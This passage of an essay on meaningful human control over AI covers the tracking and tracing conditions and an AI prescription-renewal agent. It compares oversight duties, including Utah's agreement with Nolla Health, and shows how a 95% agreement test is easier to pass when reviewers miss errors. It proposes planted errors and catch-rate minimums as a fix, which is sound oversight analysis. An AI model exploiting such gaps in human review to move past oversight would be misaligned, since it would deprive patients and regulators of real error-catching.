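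In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which began from the debate over autonomous weapons, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions that distinguish real control from nominal control. "Tracking" means the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. "Tracing" means its actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

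A signature doesn't guarantee that either condition is met. If an agent renews metformin without access to the latest kidney result, it fails the tracking condition because it cannot respond to the main reason for changing the dose. A physician who signs without seeing the result doesn't fix this. An agent that checks kidney function and stays within limits set by a well-informed chief pharmacist might meet both conditions even if nobody reviews individual cases.

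This account explains how humans can keep control of a system without a person being involved in each case. But a patient, a hospital and an insurer may have different reasons for wanting a drug renewed, and the system cannot always respond to all of them. One well-informed designer could also satisfy the tracing condition while having no means to help a particular patient. Courts would still need ordinary rules about fault, defects and compensation.

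### Which duties test whether oversight works

A regulator can easily check that a stop button exists, but has to observe people at work to find out whether they press it in time. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines this problem for Article 14. Existing duties differ in how far they measure what overseers achieve:

| Duty | What it requires | Does it test whether people catch errors? |
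|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the AI Act | A design that allows effective oversight | It could, but sets no minimum catch rate |
| EU medical device law | Reduced risk of user error | Partly, through the manufacturer's tests with users |
| FDA exemption for decision support | A clinician can review the basis of the advice | Usually not |
| Utah's agreement with Nolla Health | At least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed "hard stops" | No, it tests the AI against its reviewers |
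| Negligence law | Reasonable care | Only after harm, and only in that case |

Utah's requirement is the most precise, but inattentive reviewers make it easier to pass. Suppose Nolla's AI makes a wrong choice in 8% of prescriptions. Reviewers who notice every error agree with the AI 92% of the time, so it fails. Reviewers who notice only half the errors agree 96% of the time, so it passes and moves on to a stage with less human review. The rule on hard stops, cases the AI must refer to a physician, is a useful second test, but someone still has to notice when the AI misses one. Utah could fix this by having its outside evaluators plant errors among the cases and also set a minimum catch rate for the reviewers.
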